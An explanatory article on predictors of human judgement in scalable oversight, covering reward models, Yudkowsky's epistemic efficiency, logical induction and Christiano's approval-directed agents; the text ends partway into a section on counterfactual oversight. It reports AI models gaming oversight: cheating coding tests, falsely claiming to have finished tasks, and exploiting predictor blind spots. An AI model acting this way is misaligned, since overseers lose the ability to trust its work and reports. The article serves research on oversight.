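# Epistemically efficient predictors of human judgement in scalable oversight

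## Why would anyone predict an overseer's judgement instead of asking for it?

Developers use human judgement to train AI systems, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. Some tasks can be checked automatically, as when a computer program is run against tests, but for most tasks a person has to decide whether the work is good, for example whether a summary is fair or a plan is worthwhile. Shi, Christ and colleagues write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgement ought to guide the AI.

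A *predictor* is a model that estimates what judgement the overseer would give if asked. Many proposals for supervising capable AI systems use a predictor for most decisions and consult the overseer on only a few. How well such a proposal works depends on the predictor's mistakes, particularly on whether anyone could have foreseen them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a predictor *epistemically efficient* if it makes no foreseeable errors.

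### Too much to read, too hard to check

People are slow, and their time costs money. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind hired 475 people through a crowd-work platform to judge whether single sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The raters judged about 25 sentences an hour and took some 800 hours to rate 1,918 sentences several times each. A language model can write that many sentences in minutes. The ratings also weren't especially good. Individual raters agreed with the reference labels, which came from higher-quality raters, 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of several raters agreed 80.6% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%.

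Hiring more raters helps with volume, but it does little when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that one such contract does what the client wanted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a similar example of millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

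*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasizes difficulty, describing the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Google DeepMind's researchers now prefer the term "amplified oversight", partly because "scalable" can suggest that the problem is only one of quantity.

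Sources disagree about how much human overseers already struggle to judge what AI models do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025 that began as an internal document at Anthropic, holds that people could still understand what models of that time were doing by reading their transcripts, and that AI help was useful only because the transcripts were long. Shi and colleagues' results from October 2026 are less reassuring. On 3,957 questions typical of oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive, committees of three human raters were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. Both figures are low partly because the team chose tasks on which people and models make mistakes. The raters were also crowd workers rather than specialists. The shortage of reading time is well established, and it is fairly clear that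 ordinary raters miss things on hard material. How soon the same will be true of experts is still an open question.

Laboratories already plan to have AI predict some human judgements. Shah and colleagues write that for sufficiently powerful systems they will use AI to help with oversight rather than rely purely on people. They would keep people in the loop, and let AI systems imitate or take over some parts of human judgement as people come to trust these systems. Much of this is still only planned, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using the more elaborate scalable oversight protocols in production. But the reward model, the simplest predictor of human judgement, has been in ordinary use for years.

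### An overseer with too many grant proposals

Suppose a charitable foundation has an AI that drafts grant proposals and an overseer who approves or rejects them. The AI produces 2,000 drafts a month. The overseer needs three hours to read a draft carefully, so she can judge only 50 in her 150 working hours. For the other 1,950, the foundation uses a predictor, a model trained on her past verdicts that estimates the probability that she would approve each draft. The foundation can fund the drafts with high probabilities. It can also give the probabilities to the AI's developers, who then train the AI to write drafts that score well.

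Some reviewers already face something close to this example. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author with an AI can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle.

The predictor could predict either the overseer's *quick judgement* or her *considered judgement*. She gives a quick judgement when, for example, she skims a draft for five minutes. Her considered judgement is what she would conclude with ample time, the relevant information and whatever help she needed. The two can differ widely. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four of the five participants averaged 49% correct (the fifth, an outlier whom the team excluded from its results, scored 89%). When participants could question an AI assistant about the material,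 their accuracy rose by up to 36 percentage points across the study's two tasks, even though the assistant was unreliable.

Most of the data developers collect is closer to quick judgement than to considered judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Laboratories say they want more considered judgement. Shah and colleagues aim for the feedback a person would give if she understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

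Prediction can do more than save time, because nobody can collect considered judgements at scale. The foundation might pay its overseer to spend a week on each of ten proposals, consulting outside referees and a statistician, but it could never do so for 2,000. A model trained on those ten careful judgements, together with many quicker ones, could in principle estimate what the overseer would conclude after the same scrutiny of a draft that nobody has read. Whether models can do this is an empirical question, and it is harder to settle than whether they can predict a skim-reader's rating, because there are so few considered judgements to compare their predictions with.

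A predictor that gives probabilities should also be *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the overseer should approve about 70 in every 100 drafts to which the model assigns a 70% chance of approval, and the match should hold at other levels too. Jain and colleagues built a confidence measure for their fact-checking AI by running it 50 times on each sentence and recording what share of the valid runs agreed with the most common answer. The measure was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where the share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% overall, while human majorities were right 71.3% of the time. An organisation can use this kind of confidence measure to decide when to pay for a person's judgement.

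Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, though. If the overseer approves 30% of all drafts, a model that assigns every draft a 30% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The most familiar predictor of human judgement is the *reward model*, which learns from human ratings or comparisons to score an AI's outputs. It is central to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a model released shortly before ChatGPT.

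OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test. They first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. For the reward model, the team had language models produce several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts (user requests), and the contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. Comparisons are popular because people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either out of ten.

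The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score $r$. To turn scores into a prediction about people, developers commonly use a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

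The model's scores start out nearly meaningless, and training corrects them one comparison at a time. For each pair, the computer calculates the probability that the model had assigned to the answer the overseer chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model scores grant proposal $A$ one point above proposal $B$. The penalty is about 0.31 if the overseer prefers $A$ and about 1.31 if she prefers $B$. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the total penalty. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the predicted win probabilities move towards the win rates in the human data over many thousands of comparisons.

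Under this formula, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. It can be used to predict how a proposal would fare against another with a known score, but not whether the proposal is good or the overseer would approve it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises judging a reward model by how accurately it predicts comparisons it has not seen, by its calibration and by what happens when developers use it, and never treating its raw score as a measure of quality.

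Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage, so every reward was a prediction. Contractors could later compare answers from the improved model to help train the next reward model, but the system still learned from answers without a person looking at each one first.

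The method worked well for its time. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors whose ratings were not used in training shared this preference at about the same rate, which suggests that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of particular people. Still, Ouyang and colleagues note that they fitted the system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The "overseer" in such a system is a composite of several dozen people who sometimes disagree.

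RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct results, as in mathematics. RLHF covers what nobody can verify that way, such as style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and Lambert calls its reward a proxy at best.

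### Three separate questions

The foundation's predictor has been running for a year, and the director wants to know whether to trust it. She could mean three things by that.

The foundation can test whether the model predicts the overseer's verdict by sending her a random sample of drafts without the predictions, then comparing her verdicts with them. It can do this without a view about which proposals deserve money. But it does need to specify which verdict the model should predict, since a model that perfectly matches her verdicts after skim-reading may be a poor guide to what she would decide after a week of consideration.

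More data about the overseer's verdicts will not show whether they are right. If she undervalues proposals that use unfamiliar statistics, an accurate predictor will undervalue them too, and will do so across 2,000 drafts a month instead of the 50 she managed alone. Shah and colleagues mention a similar known problem, that reward models tend to favour longer answers. One possible source is that human raters also favour them when tired or out of their depth. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some research tasks, so approval does not indicate correctness. They expect human researchers to end up in roughly the position of a funding body that assesses the output of a grant. More time and better advice might correct some of the overseer's errors, but not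 necessarily all of them.

Suppose the predictor is accurate on last year's drafts and the overseer's verdicts on them were mostly sound. Those findings may not hold once developers train the AI on predicted approval, because last year's drafts weren't written to please the predictor and the new ones will be. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They don't measure this effect, but they cite developers' own figures for related behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to spot.

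An approval-seeking AI at the foundation could go wrong in two ways that need different remedies. It might find drafts that the predictor overrates and the overseer would reject on sight. Her random sample will expose this problem if it is large enough to include some of those drafts. Or the AI might find drafts that she would wrongly approve because the prose is polished and the flaw is in an appendix outside her field. Her verdicts will then match the predictions, so the sample won't reveal the problem.

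## What makes a predictor epistemically efficient?

No model will predict every one of the overseer's verdicts, so the foundation needs a standard that allows some mistakes. Yudkowsky defines one in his Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. A predictor is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer, within a domain, if that observer cannot foresee the direction of its errors.

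His example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody should expect it to get the exact number, but nobody should expect it to guess 10% too high either. Any reasoning that leads a person to expect the overestimate should also be available to the superintelligence, which could then correct its estimate.

A claim that a predictor is epistemically efficient has to specify an observer and a domain. For example, the overseer's assistant might be unable to improve on a model's predictions of verdicts on health proposals, even though an accountant could. The same assistant might see immediately that the model's predictions for arts proposals are too favourable.

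### Share prices, and why they are a special case

Yudkowsky's main analogy is with short-term prices in heavily traded markets. Shares in large American companies sometimes rise or fall sharply, and in hindsight the earlier price was wrong. Still, he argues that anyone who claims to be able to reliably predict 10% changes in such prices over a month is mistaken. He would be skeptical of a person who proposes to outdo an efficient agent's estimates, much as a believer in efficient markets is skeptical of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw a rise in General Motors. Even a good record may be weak evidence of skill, because a trader can earn steady money by selling options, which are in effect insurance against large price movements, until one such movement wipes out the gains.

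Suppose the foundation's predictor gives a draft an 80% chance of approval and the assistant thinks 60% is more accurate. If the predictor is efficient relative to him, he may be right about this draft, but he will lose accuracy on average if he routinely overrides it. A commenter on the Arbital page describes being in this position in a trading game. The market might well have been wrong, and a particular bet might have paid off, but the commenter expected to lose on average by betting at all.

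The stock market analogy illustrates the property well but is a poor reason to expect it in a trained model. Traders who spot a mispriced share can profit by buying or selling it, and their trades move the price. Nothing comparable happens to a reward model, whose errors remain until its developers find them and retrain it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about corporations, noting that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom many investors have known for years to be a bad choice. The bad choice persists because investors can't make money by correcting the company's decision.

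An efficient predictor must also be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that the observer uses. Yudkowsky expresses this in terms of hypotheses. If the observer can consider a usefully wider range of hypotheses than the agent, the truth will sometimes be one that only the observer can consider, and the observer will then predict better. Suppose the foundation's predictor receives the text of each draft but not the attached spreadsheet. Except through hints in the text, it cannot learn that the overseer rejects drafts whose spreadsheets don't add up, and more training on the same texts won't help. An assistant who opens the spreadsheets can foresee the predictor's errors. The extra hypotheses have to be useful, because considering the applicants' star signs, for example, would widen the assistant's range without improving the assistant's predictions.

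*Instrumental efficiency* is the corresponding property of choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best strategy the observer can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if one of its moves looks like a blunder, the player has missed something. When Yudkowsky wrote the article, he didn't think such programs were yet efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the position. Markets don't have this property, because they estimate what a company is worth but don't choose a design for its next nuclear plant. The foundation's predictor likewise only estimates a verdict, and people or other programs decide what to do with the estimate, so it needs epistemic efficiency.

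### The condition as a formula

Yudkowsky gives his definition in words, but there is a natural way to make it exact using statistics. Let $x$ be everything the observer can see about a draft. Let $Y$ be the overseer's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability of approval. The *residual* is the actual judgement minus the predicted one, $Y - p(x)$. A draft with a prediction of 0.70 leaves a residual of +0.30 if the overseer approves it and −0.70 if she rejects it, so residuals are almost never zero, even for an excellent predictor. Efficiency depends on whether the observer can tell beforehand if the residuals will average above or below zero.

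An observer who thinks she can tell has some correction in mind, such as "lower the prediction when the budget is wrong". A function $f(x, p(x))$ can express any such correction. It is positive for drafts whose prediction she would raise, negative for those she would lower, and zero for those she would leave alone. She has to compute it without seeing the verdict. The predictor is efficient relative to her if

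$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,p(x))\,(Y-p(x))\big]=0$$

for every correction $f$ that she can compute. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the domain, here the drafts that the foundation receives. A positive average would mean that her corrections tend to point the right way. A negative one would mean that she should do the opposite of what she had in mind, which is just as useful to her.

This condition has a practical meaning if the foundation measures mistakes by squared error, the average of the squared residuals. Suppose she adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of her correction to every prediction. Writing $p$ and $f$ for short, the new squared error is

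$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p-\varepsilon f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big]-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(Y-p)\big]+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big].$$

If $\mathbb{E}[f(Y-p)]$ is not zero, she can lower the error by choosing a small $\varepsilon$ with the same sign, because $\varepsilon^2$ is then tiny compared with $\varepsilon$. If it is zero, the middle term vanishes and the last term is never negative, so no correction of this kind helps, whatever its size. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove that the two conditions are equivalent, and that when they hold, combining several corrections from the observer's list doesn't help either. They take the name *multiaccuracy* for this property from research on algorithmic fairness, where a stricter property, multicalibration, has become a basis for auditing predictors.

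The formula is more demanding than the everyday word "foresee" because it covers every correction the observer could compute, including those she has no reason to try. For example, the overseer may, without realising it, be harsher on drafts with the word "framework" in the title. Any assistant can read a title, so a predictor that misses this pattern fails the condition even if no assistant has ever suspected it. The difference between the formula and the everyday word narrows as verdicts accumulate, because an observer with enough past verdicts can search them for patterns. The formula is the safer standard to aim for in oversight, since an AI trained on the predictions may learn to exploit a pattern that no person thought to look for.

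### A thousand proposals

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 proposals and approves 700. She approves only 40 of the 200 that contain budget errors, and 660 of the other 800. A simple predictor gives every proposal a 0.70 chance of approval.

| Proposals | Number | Approvals | Approval rate | Average residual if every prediction is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With budget errors | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
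| Without budget errors | 800 | 660 | 0.825 | +0.125 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0 |

The simple predictor is unbiased overall, since it predicts 700 approvals in total and the overseer gives 700. But anyone who can spot budget errors can predict where it will be wrong. Among the 200 proposals with budget errors, it predicts 140 approvals and she gives 40. Let $f$ be 1 for a proposal with a budget error and 0 for any other. The average of $f$ times the residual is then $(40-140)/1000 = -0.10$. The condition fails, and because the average is negative, the observer should lower the predictions for proposals with budget errors.

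Each prediction of 0.70 has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Lowering the prediction for the flawed proposals by a single percentage point reduces the overall figure slightly, to about 0.208. Lowering it all the way to their true approval rate, 0.20, reduces it to 0.16. If the predictor also gives the sound budgets 0.825, the squared error is

$$0.2\times(0.20\times0.80)+0.8\times(0.825\times0.175)=0.032+0.1155=0.1475.$$

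The average residual is now zero in both groups. An observer who can see only whether a proposal's budget is right cannot correct the new predictor any further, so it is efficient relative to her.

The budget-checker's predictions are still often wrong. If the foundation funds every proposal with a prediction above one half, it will fund 140 that the overseer would have rejected and turn down 40 that she would have approved, making 180 mistakes in 1,000. Using the simple predictor, it would have funded everything and made 300 mistakes. The budget-checker knows that there will be about 180 mistakes, but does not know which proposals they are.

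A statistician may be able to improve on these predictions. Suppose 100 of the 800 proposals with sound budgets misuse a statistical test, and the overseer approves 30 of those 100 and 630 of the other 700. The predictor gives all 800 an approval probability of 0.825. An observer who can recognise the misuse would lower the prediction to 0.30 for the 100 and raise it to 0.90 for the 700, which would reduce the squared error again, from 0.1475 to 0.116. The predictor is therefore inefficient relative to this observer, though it is efficient relative to someone else in the office.

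### Accuracy, calibration and superhuman ability

An accurate predictor can still be inefficient. A model might get 95% of verdicts right but always overrate former grant-holders by a few points, an error that anyone with a list of former grant-holders could correct. It is also possible for a predictor to be efficient without being accurate. If the overseer settled close cases by tossing a coin in private, the best available prediction for those cases would be 0.50, which would be efficient relative to everyone who couldn't see the coin.

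Efficiency does guarantee accuracy in comparison with the observer. Let $g(x)$ be her own estimate of the chance of approval. The difference $g(x)-p(x)$ is a correction that she can compute, so the condition applies to it, and setting $\varepsilon=1$ in the squared-error formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g-p)^2\big].$$

If a predictor is epistemically efficient relative to a person, her average squared error equals the predictor's plus the average squared gap between their estimates. So the further her estimates are from the predictor's, the worse she does on average.

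Calibration is a weaker version of the condition, in which corrections may depend only on the prediction and not on the draft. The constant 0.70 passes this weaker test perfectly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, points out that a reasoner can cheat at calibration. If too few of its "80%" claims are coming true, it can raise the average by also assigning 80% to claims it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues want unbiasedness instead, meaning that no efficient method can detect a predictable bias. An efficient predictor is also calibrated if the observer can see the predictions and adjust each prediction level separately.

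Superhuman ability is also not enough, because a system can beat a person overall and still make errors that the person could correct. The fact-checking AI that Jain and colleagues tested beat the human majority overall but lost to it on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues don't use Yudkowsky's term, and their AI was judging facts rather than predicting an overseer. But by Yudkowsky's standard it was inefficient relative to the raters, since their votes contained information that could have improved its answers. A commenter on the Arbital page glosses epistemic efficiency as being "smarter in every way" than the observer, and objects that arguments about advanced AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The gloss is about right within a single domain but a little too strong in general, because a system can be efficient in one domain and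 not in others.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't fit observers with limited time, because it allows for uncertainty about the world but not about logic. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must already be certain of every consequence of what it knows, including the 87,653rd digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a reasonable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet had time to prove. Their solution is the closest thing in mathematics to a proof that some form of epistemic efficiency is attainable.

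"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents. Each day, a slow process of deduction publishes more proven theorems, and traders place orders based on the date and the history of prices. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing time may grow as a fixed power of the number of days, but not exponentially.

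A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, when its holdings are valued in every way that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would run up a limited loss on paper until the theorem was published, and then gain 50 cents a day forever. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains that no such trader can "reliably make money" against the prices.

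The traders correspond to the observer in Yudkowsky's definition, and their orders correspond to the corrections $f$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. For any single trader, they can find prices at which it makes no trades. They then combine more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day set prices at which it can't profit. The resulting probabilities have several properties one would want from an efficient predictor. For example, if distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the program eventually gives each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. It also learns to assign high probability to statements that fit a pattern long before the deductive process can prove them one by one.

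They show that the program's average bias on a sequence of statements shrinks to zero if a fast computer could work out how the earlier ones turned out before the next prediction is due. An overseer's predictor also needs such feedback. Without it, even a good reasoner may appear to do badly. In their example, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π settles each block. Giving each statement a 50% chance is correct, yet a billion in a row may turn out true. Similarly, if an unexpected decision by the foundation's board led the overseer to reject 600 proposals, the residuals would all be negative, but that wouldn't mean anyone could have foreseen them.

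The guarantee is asymptotic, which is a serious weakness in practice. The criterion forbids unlimited winnings but permits any finite amount, so the program may make foreseeable mistakes for a very long time before it stops. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how fast it improves are poor, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A foundation that has to fund proposals this month can't rely on a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

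### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

A second line of work uses the estimator itself as the observer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced the *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The arguments needn't amount to a proof. The paper listed properties that a good estimator should have and left finding one as an open problem. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed a further requirement, the *principle of unpredictable errors*, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

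They illustrate the idea with a sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any digit is known, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the best estimate of the sum is 90. The first digit is 5, which should raise the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all 20 digits the estimate reaches the true sum, 78. The estimator should never be able to predict which way the next digit will move its estimate, because it should already have adjusted for any change it could predict. The same holds for an ideal probabilistic reasoner, whose best guess about its future estimate is always its present one.

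Christiano and colleagues tried two ways of stating the principle mathematically. In the first, an estimator's prediction of what it would estimate after seeing more arguments must equal its current estimate. But an estimator could satisfy this requirement just by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current answer. The requirement is also hard to use in designing an estimator, because it constrains only the estimator's statements about itself.

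The second version uses an average over many similar expressions in place of the estimator's estimates about itself. It requires the error to be uncorrelated with each quantity on a given list, which is the efficiency condition with the listed quantities as the corrections. One of their examples has the same structure as the budget errors. The quantity to estimate is $2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent random numbers that average zero, and the estimator reports only $3c_2$. Its estimates are right on average and its errors are unrelated to them, but anyone who looks at $c_1$ can predict the errors.

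They rejected this version as well. In one test problem, finding the best weighted combination of just two estimates was #P-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve it. In the other, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries that must be positive if all the entries are. Linear regression produced an estimator that met the condition for the three quantities on the list, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries. A natural estimator that avoided these negative estimates failed the condition. ARC's summary of the work, *Research update*, leaves open how to formalise the principle correctly.

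These failures matter for what Christiano and colleagues wanted, a general recipe for sound estimation. The formula can still define efficiency relative to an observer, because that definition only describes when a given observer has nothing to add. But the failures do show how much depends on the list of corrections. Anyone who knows that a quantity can't be negative can raise a negative estimate to zero and reduce the error. The regression met its condition only because that correction wasn't on the list. A predictor of human verdicts might likewise satisfy every correction its developers thought of and still give some answers that a person with no special knowledge could improve. The #P-hardness result is a separate reason for caution, because meeting the condition exactly can be infeasible even for a very short list, although the result concerns one artificial problem and is little guide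 to typical data.

ARC has proposed an application that resembles the foundation's problem. Suppose developers trust a slow neural network and have trained a fast one to imitate it. They want to estimate the slow network's output on an unfamiliar input without running it. ARC suggests basing the estimate on an explanation of why the two networks agree on familiar inputs, together with the fast network's internal calculations on the new one. If the explanation no longer applies, the estimate should differ from the fast network's output. Nobody has built the heuristic estimator this requires.

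### Must a superintelligence be efficient?

A comment on the Arbital page gives a short proof that sufficiently capable systems are efficient at everything. The first premise is that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. The second is that superintelligences are by definition better than people at predicting the residual errors in their own predictions. If people could foresee an error in a superintelligence's predictions, the superintelligence could foresee it too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So people cannot foresee any errors in its predictions.

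The logic is sound, but the second premise nearly assumes the conclusion. The claim that people can never foresee an error that the superintelligence misses is the claim that it is efficient, without the last step of applying the correction. If the premise is true by definition, it only specifies what "superintelligence" means, and the argument gives no reason to think that any particular system is superintelligent. A developer would have to establish the premise for her own system, which is no easier than establishing efficiency directly.

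A weaker premise, that the system is better on average than people at predicting its own residuals, proves too little. The system might detect nine of ten biases in its predictions while a person detects only three. If one of her three is the bias the system missed, she can still foresee an error that it cannot.

The first premise is also open to question, at least for oversight. A system that aims for accurate beliefs has a reason to correct a known bias in them. But the foundation depends on the predictions the system reports, and a system whose training rewarded something other than accuracy might report a prediction it could have improved. A plain reward model doesn't examine its own errors, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

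Another comment on the page claims, more modestly, that efficiency is "extremely plausible" given enough raw cognitive power. Logical induction gives this some support without circularity, since it starts from an explicit algorithm and proves that no efficiently computable trader can exploit it forever. But that proof covers mathematical statements and assumes unlimited time. Developers have to measure whether a real model, with a fixed budget and a few thousand verdicts, predicts an overseer efficiently.

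### The observers that matter for oversight

The weakest standard in the discussion is efficiency relative to an average graduate. The commenter on the Arbital page who questioned the importance of efficiency was still willing to start work on AI safety by assuming that a system meets this standard. For the foundation, meeting it would mean that a competent assistant could not improve the predictions by looking over the drafts, though a specialist might still catch errors.

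The overseer herself is a harder case, because with three hours to study a draft she can decide whether to approve it, and she then knows the residual exactly. No predictor that sometimes errs could be efficient relative to an overseer with that much time. The standard makes sense only if she has less time or help than the judgement would take, such as five minutes to glance at a draft and its prediction. If the predictor is efficient relative to the five-minute overseer, she gains nothing by adjusting its numbers after a glance, so she has to either leave the prediction alone or spend the three hours. When the target is her considered judgement, she is a limited observer even with a whole afternoon, because that judgement would need much more.

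By Yudkowsky's strongest standard, an agent is simply "efficient" if it is both epistemically and instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity across all domains. He thinks such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. A predictor of grant verdicts would need only epistemic efficiency, and only for those verdicts. It would still have to make predictions that no accountant, statistician or close colleague of the overseer could correct. It would then also be efficient relative to the graduate and the five-minute overseer, since humanity as a whole can make any correction that either of them can.

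The AI being overseen does not fit on this scale, because it may be worse than a graduate at reading the overseer's moods but far better than any person at finding flaws in its own draft. If it knows of a flaw that nobody else could detect, it may be able to foresee that the predictor will misjudge the draft, even when no human can.

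## Can a predicted overseer stand in for the real one?

In the 2010s Paul Christiano designed AI systems that would act on predictions of an overseer's judgement and rarely ask the overseer. The concept of epistemic efficiency applies naturally to these designs, though he didn't describe them that way. If people can foresee that the predictor will be wrong about some kind of action, they can also foresee that the AI will handle it badly. In December 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, about how accurate such predictions would be and what would happen when they failed.

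### Acting on expected approval

Most worries about advanced AI concern *goal-directed* systems, which choose the action they expect to serve a goal best. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an alternative, the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

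The simplest version assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to answers in ordinary English. For each action, it predicts how good the overseer would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the averages. The foundation's AI might do this for "fund the draft", "reject it" and "ask the applicant for a better budget" without needing the overseer to rate any of them.

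An approval-directed agent is limited by its overseer's judgement as well as its own. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves she thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano hopes to loosen this limit by having the agent predict the judgements of a better-equipped overseer, with many assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. The overseer could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should examine next. If the program makes billions of these decisions a second, each the one she would choose after careful thought, it could play far better than she does. But nobody could collect that many ratings, so the design depends almost entirely on prediction.

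Christiano argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If the overseer is apathetic and would judge actions only superficially, the agent would do careless work, and people would notice. A goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a reason to hide the problem. Christiano thinks that approval-directed agents sometimes also fail gracefully when they have the right overseer but reason badly about her. However, an agent that wrongly predicts approval for a drastic action may take it before anyone notices the error.

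In Christiano's bridge example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests that she should rate crossing an unsafe bridge very badly and penalise needless caution only a little. For instance, if staying put always earned 0.995, the agent would stay put. But if it underestimated the risk of collapse as 0.4%, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.996 and the agent would cross. This error of 0.6 percentage points would reverse the decision while hardly affecting most measures of accuracy.

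Christiano also wants the agent to consult the real overseer when the stakes are high, even if it already knows what she will say. An agent that is wrong about her answer can be just as confident as one that is right, so an agent that asked only when unsure would fail to ask in the cases where asking matters most.

He is less comfortable with an agent that has to learn what "approval" means from rated examples alone, which is roughly how a reward model learns. He calls the idea promising but wouldn't use it in a high-stakes setting.

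### A one-in-100,000 chance of being asked

People often distinguish between a human *in* the loop, who tells a system what to do, and a human *on* the loop, who watches it and can override it. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano adds *counterfactual oversight*, in which the system usually acts on what the human would have said.

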